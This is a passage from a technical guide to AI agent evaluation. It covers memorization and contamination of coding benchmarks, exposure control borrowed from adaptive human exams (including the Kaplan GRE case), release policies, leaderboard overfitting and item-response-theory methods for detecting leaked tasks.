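Muthupandiyan and colleagues leave open how much memory contributed to the results, but one of their baselines helps to answer this. They ran ProteinMPNN's original training code for 12 hours on the same hardware, and the resulting model reached 89% of the released tool's performance. Claude Opus 5, given only the abstract, averaged 101%. Reciting the original code would not have been enough for that score, so the agent must have added something, even though Sonnet found signs of recall in all three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82%, below the baseline, so the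 comparison does not show how much it relied on recall. On any task with a graded score, designers can likewise run the canonical solution under the agent's conditions.

### Comparing older tasks with newer ones, and one benchmark with another

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, compared benchmarks by having two Claude models name the files that a fix would change. They used SWE-bench Verified, 500 issues from BeetleBox (a collection of bugs from other popular projects), and two sets of issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that adds new issues regularly. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

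| Benchmark | All files, from the issue alone | At least one file, from the issue alone | At least one file, with a list of the project's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues describe performance in the first column as about 3 times better than on SWE-rebench and almost 6 times better than on BeetleBox. They consider the gap a sign that the models had seen the tasks in training.

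Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap, though it is real. Finding all the files is harder when a fix changes several, which seems to happen more often in the other benchmarks, since their first two columns are much further apart. If one correct file is enough, the advantage over the other benchmarks falls to about twofold. Once the model could see a list of the files, it did slightly better on the January issues than on SWE-bench Verified. An agent taking the real test can always list the files, so much of what it remembers may save it time without changing whether it passes.

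*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' accuracy on papers from before and after their training cutoffs. The agents reran the analyses behind 54 published papers, using the original data and code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got 93.3% of the tasks right for the earlier papers and 96.2% for the later ones. OpenAI's Codex got 62.9% and 62.5%. These figures show no sign of recall, but remembering the results would have helped little, because the agents had everything they needed to calculate the answers.

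The study also contains a sharper test of recall, though it was designed for another purpose. Ten tasks were missing some of the data or code, so the correct answer was that the result couldn't be reproduced. An agent that remembered the published number might well have given it, but neither agent did in any of three runs. When the researchers added the paper itself to the folder, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 63.3%, because it tended to report the numbers printed there. Since it was evidently willing to report published numbers when it had them, its earlier answers are fairly good evidence that it didn't remember these. But ten tasks are very few. An agent with a 25% chance of giving a remembered number on each task would still give none in ten tasks about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

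### Why the gain in scores is hard to find

If memory raises scores, a model should do better on the tasks it remembers than on the others. Ding and colleagues compared scores on tasks with more than 50% containment with scores on the rest, and Cuadron and Gupta did the same for projects whose code a model could continue nearly word for word.

| Model | Benchmark | Remembered | Difference in pass rate, in points |
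|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | E2E-SWE | 30 of 186 tasks | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | E2E-SWE | 25 of 186 tasks | +9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | E2E-SWE | 24 of 186 tasks | +5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | BOBA | 56 of 140 projects | −4.6 (−17.6 to +7.9) |
| Claude Opus 5 | BOBA | 33 of 140 projects | +8.9 (−4.6 to +21.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | BOBA | 18 of 140 projects | +10.6 (−7.3 to +28.4) |
| Claude Fable 5 | BOBA | 19 of 140 projects | −7.2 (−24.4 to +10.5) |

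Four of the differences are positive and three are negative. Every interval that Cuadron and Gupta report includes zero.

These results don't contradict the 2025 SWE-bench studies, which measured whether models could name files or reproduce code, not how much this helped an agent pass. Scores did fall by 6 to 14 points in the study that disguised the SWE-bench projects, though removing helpful names may explain part of the drop. There is also good reason to expect a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified than on the newer benchmarks.

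Probably the most important way recall can affect results is that some SWE-bench tests reward agents for remembering details the task doesn't state, such as the name `edit_only`. For E2E-SWE, engineers wrote each specification to cover everything in the tests, and AI reviewers then looked for omissions. In a later check of 744 attempts, a model used as a judge attributed a failure to the task in 29. Excusing those failures would have changed only 16 results (2.2%), so agents had very little to gain from remembering unstated details.

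Memory has more room to affect results in BOBA. When two models examined 4,787 failed requests, they attributed 795 (17%) to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. An effect of memory would be easier to detect on those tests than in a comparison of whole projects, which includes many requests where memory makes no difference.

Recall also helps less on longer tasks. An agent that remembers a two-line fix has the whole answer. But the median project behind an E2E-SWE task has 7,360 lines of code, and the agent's version must pass every hidden test, so a mistake in the part it doesn't remember is enough to fail. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each request in a BOBA chain, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all 20 is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. If it remembers three of the solutions perfectly, which is 15% of the work, its chance rises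 by only 6 points, to 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 42%.

Memory also adds little on easy tasks, which the agent would have passed anyway. The remembered tasks are also unlikely to be a random sample, because models tend to remember popular projects, which have many copies online. These projects may be larger and harder to rebuild than obscure ones. Suppose an agent would pass 58% of the remembered tasks without memory and 68% of the others. If memory adds 10 points, the agent will pass 68% of both groups, and comparing them will show no gain. If popular projects are instead easier, because they follow familiar conventions, the comparison will overstate the gain.

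A substantial gain on the remembered tasks may raise the overall score only slightly when those tasks are few. For Claude Opus 5 on E2E-SWE, 9.6 extra points on 25 of 186 tasks add 9.6 × 25/186 = 1.3 points overall. The same gain would raise the overall score more if the model remembered half the tasks.

### A non-significant difference is not proof of no effect

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one as large. A nonsignificant difference may mean that there is no effect, or that the test was too small to detect one. Cuadron and Gupta note of their own results that "nonsignificance is not equivalence". Their interval for Claude Opus 5 includes both zero and a gain of 21 points.

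Ding and colleagues give no intervals. A rough calculation for Claude Opus 5, which treats every task as one independent attempt with a pass rate of about 68%, gives a standard error of

√(0.68 × 0.32 × (1/25 + 1/161)) ≈ 0.10

The 95% interval runs from −10 to +29 points, about 20 points on either side of the estimate. If memory really added 10 points on those tasks, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in six.

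Before arguing that memory makes no important difference, the evaluator has to decide how large a difference would be important. If the limit is 5 points, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and +5. None of the four intervals from BOBA is nearly narrow enough. At a pass rate of 68%, an interval that narrow would require about 670 remembered tasks and 670 others, far more than most agent benchmarks contain. Running the same 25 tasks repeatedly reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't increase the number of tasks in the sample.

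A second model can help with the problem of unequal difficulty. Suppose model A remembers some of the tasks and model B remembers none of them. The evaluator can use B to estimate how hard the remembered tasks are:

gain from memory ≈ (A on remembered tasks − A on the others) − (B on remembered tasks − B on the others)

If A passes 68% of both groups, while B passes 50% of the remembered tasks and 60% of the others, the estimated gain is 0 − (−10) = 10 points. GPT-5.6 Sol could serve as B for E2E-SWE, because its code never exceeded 14.4% containment. The estimate depends on the assumption that the remembered tasks are harder by the same amount for both models. Its interval is also even wider than that of the simple comparison, because it includes random variation in both models' results.

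### The minimum report

An evaluator who publishes a score on tasks with public solutions should report at least the following:

1. Which probes they ran, with the exact threshold for calling a task suspect.
2. How many tasks each probe covered, and how many times the model refused or gave no usable answer.
3. What the same probe found on a control, such as code from after the training cutoff or a model that doesn't remember the tasks.
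4. How many tasks were suspect, and the score with and without them, with intervals.

A comparison of models should exclude from every model's results any task that at least one of them is suspected of having memorized. Otherwise each model is scored on a different set of tasks, and one may rank higher only because the tasks removed from its set were hard.

Below is an example report for Claude Opus 5 on E2E-SWE. The score without suspect tasks is calculated from the published difference, and the intervals are rough estimates that treat each task as one attempt.

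We compared Claude Opus 5's code with the original project on all 186 tasks, using one run per task, and called a task suspect if more than 50% of the 12-token windows in the model's code also occurred in the original. Twenty-five tasks were suspect. GPT-5.6 Sol, which we used as a control, had no suspect tasks, and its highest overlap was 14.4%. Claude Opus 5 passed 67.7% of all tasks (61% to 74%) and about 66.4% of the 161 that were not suspect (59% to 74%). We did not ask the model to continue the original code, and we did not search its transcripts for recalled details, so it may have remembered other solutions in a form that this comparison misses.

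## Limiting how often each task is seen

A newly written task has no published solution for a model to remember, but once someone runs it, the agent's developer may keep a copy, and a later model may be trained on it. A task's exposure is how often evaluators have shown it, and to whom. Organizations that run exams have tried to control exposure for decades, and one of their failures shows why this is difficult.

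### How Kaplan memorized the GRE

In November 1993, Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced a computerized version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools require. The computer chose each question based on the student's earlier answers, so a student who did well got harder questions. This adaptive design made the test about half as long as the paper version.

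ETS gave the paper test four times a year, with different questions each time. It offered the computerized test almost every day and couldn't write new questions that quickly, so it reused a pool of questions. The first pool stayed in use for about eleven months, according to the judge in a later lawsuit (Motz, 1997, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*).

In the second half of 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan had 22 employees take the test and report the questions they remembered. Kaplan sent ETS a list of about 200 questions. It said these were 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If both figures are right, the pool had fewer than 300 questions. Kaplan had an interest in making the problem look serious, but ETS's president later conceded in a deposition that one or two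 good memorizers could have given a later student a substantial advantage.

ETS suspended the test for a week, offered it less often in 1995, began rotating several question pools, and wrote new ones faster. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorize and reproduce the questions again.

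ETS had known about the risk. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardized tests, quotes internal documents in which ETS test developers worried that groups of students might memorize parts of the question pool and combine them. One developer wrote that no amount of exposure control could rule this out.

### Why a few questions get most of the use

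An adaptive test usually picks the question that will reveal most about the student's ability. In a common statistical model, the information from a question is

information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

*P* is the student's chance of answering correctly, and *a* is the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply *P* rises with ability. A question is most informative when *P* is 0.5, because the result is then hardest to predict.

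Discrimination (*a*) has a large effect because the formula squares it. A question with *a* = 1 whose difficulty perfectly matches the student's ability provides 0.25 units of information. One with *a* = 2 provides 0.36 even if the student has a 90% chance of getting it right. The computer therefore keeps choosing the few questions with high discrimination. It also usually starts with the same estimate of everyone's ability, so without some randomness every student would get the same first question.

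van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, simulated a 50-question adaptive version of the Law School Admission Test. The pool held 753 questions, some of them grouped around a shared passage, which made 353 separate questions and passages to choose from. Without exposure control, 38 of these went well over the limit of 25% of test-takers, and on average 70% of test-takers saw them.

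When van der Linden and Veldkamp enforced the limit, the ability estimates were almost as accurate as before. The other questions were used more often, because average exposure always equals the length of the test divided by the size of the pool, which here is 50/753, or 6.6%. Only a shorter test or a larger pool can reduce this average.

### The Sympson–Hetter method

In 1985, Sympson and Hetter proposed a way to limit the exposure of popular questions, and testing programmes still use versions of it. It separates selecting a question from administering it. The computer selects the most informative question, then uses a random draw to decide whether the student actually gets it:

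P(administered) = P(administered | selected) × P(selected) ≤ *r*

Here *r* is the highest share of students who may see any one question. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe the procedure, which works as follows:

1. The designer chooses *r*, for example 0.2.
2. A computer simulates thousands of tests, using students whose abilities resemble those of the real ones, and counts how often it selects each question.
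3. Each question gets a control parameter, which is its probability of being administered once selected. A question selected in 60% of simulated tests gets 0.2/0.6, or one in three. A question selected in less than 20% gets 1, because it needs no limit.
4. The computer repeats the simulation with these parameters. Blocking one question makes the computer select others more often, so a question that was at 15% may now be at 35% and need a parameter of 0.57. The designer repeats the process until the parameters settle.
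5. In the real test, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each selected question. If the number is no greater than the parameter, the student gets the question. Otherwise the computer blocks it for that student and considers the next most informative one.

The simulations take time, and the designer has to rerun them whenever the pool or the mix of students changes. The method also may not increase the use of neglected questions much, according to the *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024). And a question that only 10% of all students see may still go to nearly everyone at one level of ability, so later versions set a separate limit for each level. Separate limits would matter for agents too, since the leading models are close in ability and an adaptive test would tend to give them the same hard tasks.

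Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, write that a common standard for high-stakes tests is to show each question in no more than about 20% of test sessions. They aimed for 1% in two vocabulary sections of the Duolingo English Test, and the most exposed questions in their simulations reached 1.09% to 1.24%. Few agent evaluations could come close to 1%, because it requires a large pool of tasks. If each run uses 40 tasks, a 1% limit requires at least 40/0.01 = 4,000 tasks, while a 20% limit requires at least 200.

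### How much two tests overlap

The overlap rate is the average proportion of questions that two examinees share, a definition that *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (2017) takes from earlier research. It measures how much one examinee could help the next. If *rᵢ* is the share of tests that include question *i*, and each test has *L* questions, then with many examinees

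overlap = (sum of all *rᵢ*²) / *L*

The chance that two tests both include question *i* is *rᵢ*². Adding these chances gives the expected number of shared questions, and dividing that number by *L* gives the expected proportion.

Suppose an evaluation has 400 tasks and uses 40 in each run. If it draws them at random, every task has an exposure of 10%, and two runs overlap by 10% on average. If instead it uses the same 20 tasks in every run and draws the other 20 at random from the remaining 380, the average overlap rises to (20 × 1² + 380 × (20/380)²) / 40, or about 53%. A designer who reported only average exposure would miss this increase, because average exposure is still 10%.

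Limiting every task's exposure also limits the overlap. If no *rᵢ* is greater than 0.2, the sum of the squares can't exceed 0.2 × *L*, so the overlap can't exceed 20%.

### Why an agent's developer is like an organized group

Low exposure and low overlap protect tests taken by humans, because a student who remembers a few questions can tell some friends, most of whom will get different questions. This reasoning fails for agents in two ways.

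First, one leak can spread much further. If a developer trains a model on a leaked task, the leak affects every copy of that model and may affect every successor trained on the same data.

Second, a person who takes a test remembers some of it, but running a model doesn't change its weights. The organization running the model, however, can keep a record of the test. An evaluator who runs a downloaded model on a sealed machine exposes the tasks to nobody. But most leading models run only on their developers' servers, which receive the text of every task. A developer can collect the tasks by saving complete transcripts, whereas Kaplan needed 22 people to collect 200 questions from memory.

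The relevant figure is therefore the share of the pool that a developer has ever received, and it grows with every run. If each run draws 40 of the 400 tasks at random, a given task has a 90% chance of staying out of any one run, so after *n* runs the developer has received 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the pool:

| Run | Share of the pool received so far | Share of this run's tasks that the developer already had |
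|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 0% |
| 5th | 41% | 34% |
| 10th | 65% | 61% |
| 22nd | 90% | 89% |

A developer that tests several versions of each model could reach 22 runs within weeks. The Sympson–Hetter method wouldn't reliably keep a task from appearing over that many runs, because even a task limited to 20% of runs has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

A better approach is to divide the 400 tasks into ten sets of 40 with similar difficulty, give every developer the same set at about the same time, and then retire it, so that no developer gets a task it has seen before. The old paper GRE, which was given on a few dates a year with new questions each time, is therefore a better model for agent evaluations than the adaptive test that ETS introduced alongside it. The disadvantage is that the pool runs out after ten rounds. Random draws can continue indefinitely,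 but their scores become less and less meaningful.

If a developer promises not to keep transcripts, the evaluator can treat that developer's runs as less risky, but usually can't verify the promise. It therefore helps to keep a log for each task that records the date of every run, the developer, where the model ran and any agreement about the data. Van der Linden and Veldkamp suggest stricter limits for questions that are easy to memorize and for places where leaks are more likely. For agents, that might mean retiring a task with a two-line answer after one run on a developer's servers, but using a task a few times if its solution takes thousands of lines.

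### Adaptive tests for language models

Adaptive testing could still reduce exposure by making each run shorter. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called ATLAS and tests it on five sets of short questions about subjects such as science, arithmetic and common sense. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative questions instead of using Sympson–Hetter, and stops once its estimate of the model's ability is precise enough.

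Across the five sets, the overlap between two models' ATLAS tests was 11% to 24%. Li and colleagues describe this as low, and it is far below the 100% overlap of a fixed test. On HellaSwag, a set of 5,600 common-sense questions, ATLAS needed an average of 41 questions at its strictest precision setting, and the overlap was 11.3%. Drawing 41 questions at random from all 5,600 would give an overlap of only 0.7%. To reach 11.3%, the random draw would have to be from about 360 questions. Choosing from the top five spreads use only among questions that are already chosen often.

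The paper's average exposure figures are harder to use. At the loosest setting, each HellaSwag test drew 30 questions from a pool of 5,600, so average exposure should be about 0.5%, but the paper gives 4.8%. Li and colleagues may have left out the questions that no model received when they calculated the average. If so, the tests used only about 620 of the 5,600 questions.

Small pools are much worse at limiting how often each question is seen. Li and colleagues also tested ATLAS on individual subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. In three subjects, with pools of 77, 84 and 94 questions, the strictest setting gave every model every question. At the loosest setting, the college chemistry test shrank from 77 questions to about 18, but two models' tests still overlapped by 42%. These results are more relevant to agent benchmarks than those for HellaSwag, because agent benchmarks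 usually have only tens or hundreds of tasks.

To choose questions well, an adaptive test also needs estimates of how difficult and how informative each one is. Li and colleagues estimated this from the answers of 3,467 to 4,680 models per set, all of which had attempted every question. Collecting such data for a private pool of agent tasks would be very expensive and would expose the whole pool unless the evaluator ran all the models itself.

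Sharpnack and colleagues partly solve this by predicting a new question's difficulty from features such as how common its words are, and using the question in the real test immediately. Its answers count for less until enough people have attempted it. This avoids a separate trial, which would expose the question before it counted. The designer of an agent evaluation could also give a new task a low weight at first, though predictions of difficulty are likely to be much less accurate for a ten-hour programming job than for a vocabulary question.

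### Choosing a release policy

The designer also has to decide what to publish. The common policies protect against different things, and designers often combine them.

| Policy | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | Training on published tasks | Developers' servers receive the tasks during runs, and outsiders can't check them |
| Public and private split | Training on the private part, while outsiders can study the public part | The two parts are so alike that practising on one helps with the other |
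| Canary string | Accidental training on the benchmark's files | Developers don't filter for it, or someone copies the task without it |
| Family of variants | Reuse of one leaked answer | The model learns the method for the whole family |
| Rolling replacement | Long exposure of any one task | New tasks cost money and may differ in difficulty from the old ones |

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. The designer puts it in every file of the benchmark so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. The designer can also test a model by giving it the first half of the string. If the model completes the rest, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained the string. Failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because models don't memorize everything they train on.

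A canary string protects only the files that the designer controls. For instance, the `kernS` repair is in SymPy's public code, where nobody will add a string to help a benchmark. A project's licence has a similar limitation. SWE-bench Pro uses public projects with restrictive licences, partly because commercial developers might avoid training on them. *AgentSeal*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, found copies of the reference solution outside the original project for 234 of them (32%). For 148 tasks (20%), code from the hidden tests was visible in the original pull request.

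These figures show that copies of the tests were available, not that models memorized them. The copies couldn't be dated, so some may be more recent than a given model's training data, and others may come from people who were running the benchmark. Still, the figures show that "hidden" tests are hidden only from the agent during a run. Anyone collecting code from the web could have read some of them years earlier.

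A public/private split works best when the two parts differ enough that practising on the public part doesn't help much with the private one, as the ARC Prize Foundation intended for ARC-AGI-3. Families of variants work best for tasks that a generator can produce, like the delivery problem. For handwritten tasks, rolling replacement is usually the only option that keeps working after a leak. Van der Linden and Veldkamp suggest replacing questions once they reach a set number of exposures. This is more sensible than replacing them by age, since a task that nobody has run can safely stay in the pool.

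### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A private set may contain as many faulty tasks as a public one, but outsiders can't find them and have to trust the organization that runs the benchmark. With a public set, they can check for themselves. For example, anyone who doubts OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken can examine the tasks.

That trust can be misplaced. In May 1994, ETS assured a New York State Senate committee that the GRE was secure because it used many pools of questions at once, when it was using only one. People outside ETS had no proof of the problem until Kaplan's employees memorized the questions.

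Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He wants publishers to report, with each score, what reviewers found and removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, how they checked for leaks, and the score on any cleaner subset. He would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal) but disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how it was vetted.

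Most of what Ganhotra asks for doesn't require publishing tasks that are still in use. However, the organization being judged would write much of the audit trail, and ETS's assurance to the senators would have seemed acceptable in one. A fully open evaluation solves this problem by publishing tasks, checks and transcripts for anyone to examine, but future models can then train on all of them.

Publishing used tasks would also remove an unfair advantage. A developer that has run a private benchmark many times may have most of the tasks in its logs, while a newcomer has none. According to FairTest, New York later extended some of its disclosure rules to adaptive exams partly for a similar reason, to give all students equal access to questions already used.

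The best compromise is probably to keep tasks secret while they count toward scores, then publish them after retiring them, along with their checks and the agents' transcripts. If the designer assigned tasks to sets at random within each level of difficulty, a retired set of 40 is a fair sample of the whole pool. If outsiders find that 12 of the 40 are broken, they can estimate that about 30% of the pool is broken, give or take 14 percentage points. Even an estimate this rough would have been enough to reveal the problems in SWE-bench Pro. An independent auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement and examine the tasks still in use.

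### What repeated scores reveal

A hidden set can leak even if nobody outside sees its answers, because every score contains a little information about them. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this in machine-learning competitions like those on Kaggle, where participants get the questions, submit answers as often as the rules allow, and see their score on a public leaderboard.

Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers. A participant who knows nothing about the subject can still climb the leaderboard:

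1. Submit many lists of random answers. Each will get about 50% right, some slightly more and some slightly less.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of these lists gave.

Each list that the participant keeps agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 500 random lists would raise the score on 4,000 hidden answers to about 58%, but the participant would still get 50% on new questions. Kaggle guards against this by using a separate private set for the final ranking, but that doesn't make the public leaderboard more accurate.

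Something similar can happen with agents even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of an agent on the same 400 tasks, and each would pass 60% of such tasks in the long run. Each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points from chance alone. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 50 will be about 5.5 points too high on average, and the developer will naturally publish that one. The versions would probably pass many of the same tasks, so the actual overestimate would be smaller.

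Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 2 points and an agent's best score is 60%. If the next version scores 61%, the developer sees 60% again and can't tell whether the change helped a little or did harm. If the version after that scores 64%, the developer sees 64%. This keeps developers from choosing changes based on small chance differences in score.

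Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it from the data:

margin = *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the new version and the previous best. If the two versions get different results on 40 of 400 tasks, *s* is about 0.32 and the margin is about 1.6 percentage points, so the new version must pass at least seven more tasks than the previous best to get a new score.

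With full scores, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the error by ten. With the Ladder, the error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so the same increase multiplies it by about 1.3. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true ones. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, which suggests that it does little harm to honest participants. The rerun is weaker evidence of the Ladder's benefit, since the original competition had little overfitting.

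The mathematical guarantee is too weak to be useful for most agent evaluations. With 400 tasks and 50 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the displayed score is within about 44 points of the true score. The actual error should be far smaller than this worst case, but a designer with 400 tasks has to rely on the experiments rather than the theorem.

Participants can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator should therefore keep one record per developer, covering all its models and any partners that submit on its behalf.

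The Ladder is most useful when the evaluator runs the agent on its own machines and releases only the score, because it limits what a developer can learn from scores but not from the tasks themselves. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read the transcripts, write its own tests for the same tasks and score as many new versions as it likes without submitting anything. Retiring the tasks then protects the evaluation better than withholding the scores.

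## Detecting when a task has become easier through leakage

A designer can see from a log of runs which tasks a developer has received, but not whether the developer trained a model on them. Training on them should make the new model pass those tasks more often, but newer models pass almost every task more often anyway. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a higher pass rate on any one of its tasks would be weak evidence of a leak. The designer has to find tasks whose pass rates rose more than the models' general improvement can explain.

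### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Testing programmes do this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that explain each result by the examinee's ability and the question's difficulty. For an agent and a task, a common version is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent passes, θ (theta) is the agent's ability, and *b* is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. As in adaptive testing, *a* is the discrimination. The function exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) gives the same formula for language-model benchmarks.

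An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. An agent whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if *a* is 1 and 88% if *a* is 2. A computer estimates all the values together by finding those that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Suppose a new model has an ability of 2 and its predecessor had 1. With *a* = 1, the chance of passing rises from 73% to 88% on a task of difficulty 0, from 27% to 50% on one of difficulty 2, and from 2% to 5% on one of difficulty 5. None of these tasks has changed in difficulty, but a designer who compared only the raw gains would wrongly suspect leakage in the middle one because its gain is the largest.

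The scale has no natural zero, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. When all models start passing more often, we therefore can't tell from the pass rates alone whether the models improved or all the tasks became easier. Goldstein (2004), in *Measuring educational standards*, makes this point about school exams. In one of his examples, a study of British reading scores from the late 1940s to the early 1960s suggested that the test had become harder because the language had changed.

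To tell whether a task's pass rate rose because models improved or because the task leaked, the designer has to assume that something stayed the same, such as the difficulty of a set of anchor tasks. If models pass the anchors more often, the designer counts the gain as ability and can then look for other tasks whose pass rates rose by more than that gain predicts.

### Drift without a leak

Item parameter drift is a change in a question's statistical properties over time, a definition that Xin Li's study of reused test questions takes from Goldstein (1983). The classic example is in *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift* (Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger, 1988). Over ten years, some questions in a College Board physics test became easier and others harder, depending on their content, as American schools changed what they emphasized. Bock and colleagues found no drift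 in the questions' discrimination.

A task can become easier without leaking. For example, if developers train their models on more database work, database tasks will become easier relative to other tasks, even if the ones in the test haven't leaked. Drift in relative difficulty is therefore a reason to investigate a task, but the designer needs other evidence to establish a leak.

### A task passed in 18 of 20 runs

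Suppose a delivery-planning task has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and a model's results on other tasks put its ability at 2. The model should pass in half its runs, but it passes in 18 of 20. There are 190 ways to fail two runs, 20 ways to fail one and one way to fail none, so the chance of at least 18 passes under the old difficulty is

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

Solving the formula for *b* gives the difficulty that would fit a 90% pass rate:

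*b* = θ − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *a* = 2 − ln 9 ≈ −0.2

The task appears to have become 2.2 units easier. Even in a pool of 400 tasks, chance would produce a result this extreme in fewer than one round in ten. But the calculation treats 20 runs of one model as 20 independent examinees, so the evidence of a leak is weaker than it looks.

A model may be unusually good at a route-planning task, perhaps because its developer trained it on a lot of route planning, and so pass nearly every run without having seen the task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Part of the excess arises because the 60% figure relies on how long each task takes people,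 an imperfect guide to its difficulty for AI.

To allow for this, Nguyen and Fithian give each model its own pass rate on each task, scattered around the rate predicted from the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Suppose the scatter is so wide that, on a task with a predicted rate of 50%, a model's own rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Every number of passes from 0 to 20 is then equally likely. The chance of at least 18 is therefore 3/21, or 14%, so the result would hardly be surprising.

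Spreading the same 20 runs over several unrelated models, all with an ability of 2, makes the evidence much stronger:

| Models | Runs per model | Chance of at least 18 passes without a change in the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14% |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.02% |

Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking one model again may reduce noise but doesn't add another independent respondent.

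Comparing models from several developers also helps locate the cause. If only one developer's models do better than expected, and that developer received the task, a leak to that developer becomes more likely. If everyone's models do better, the solution may have become public, or the original difficulty estimate may have been wrong.

### Weak models that pass hard tasks

Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, describe a leak by assuming that a share π of examinees know the answer and always get the question right, while the rest perform as before:

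*p*(after the leak) = π + (1 − π) × *p*(before)

For agents, π could be the share of runs in which an exposed model recalls the solution. The table applies the formula to the delivery task with π = 0.4 and compares the result with an ordinary drop in difficulty that has the same effect on a model of ability 2.

| Ability | Before | After a leak | After a fall in difficulty from 2 to 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
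| −1 | 5% | 43% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 95% | 97% | 98% |

The weak model's results help the most in telling the two apart, while the strong model's help very little. A designer who suspects a leak should also test the developer's smaller models, if they are recent enough to have trained on the task.

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023) reports an experiment consistent with this. When the researchers put some questions and their answers in the models' prompts, the estimated "guessing" parameter (the pass rate of even the weakest examinee) was significantly higher for those questions. Copying an answer from a prompt is easy, but a weak agent might remember the idea behind a long programming task and still fail to carry it out, so a leak could raise its pass rate much less than the formula predicts.

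### Watching a whole pool

Testing programmes reuse questions for years, so they check them after every round. Veerkamp and Glas (2000), in *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing*, proposed re-estimating each question's parameters from new answers and testing for drift with a method from industrial quality control, the cumulative sum. In a common form of it, the designer updates one number per task after each round:

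*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − *k*)

Here *z* is how far the task's pass rate exceeds the expected rate, in standard errors, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the designer flags a task when *S* rises above 4. Four rounds with *z* values of 1.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.9 take *S* to 0.9, 2.2, 2.9 and 4.3. No single round reaches the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but together they trigger the flag.

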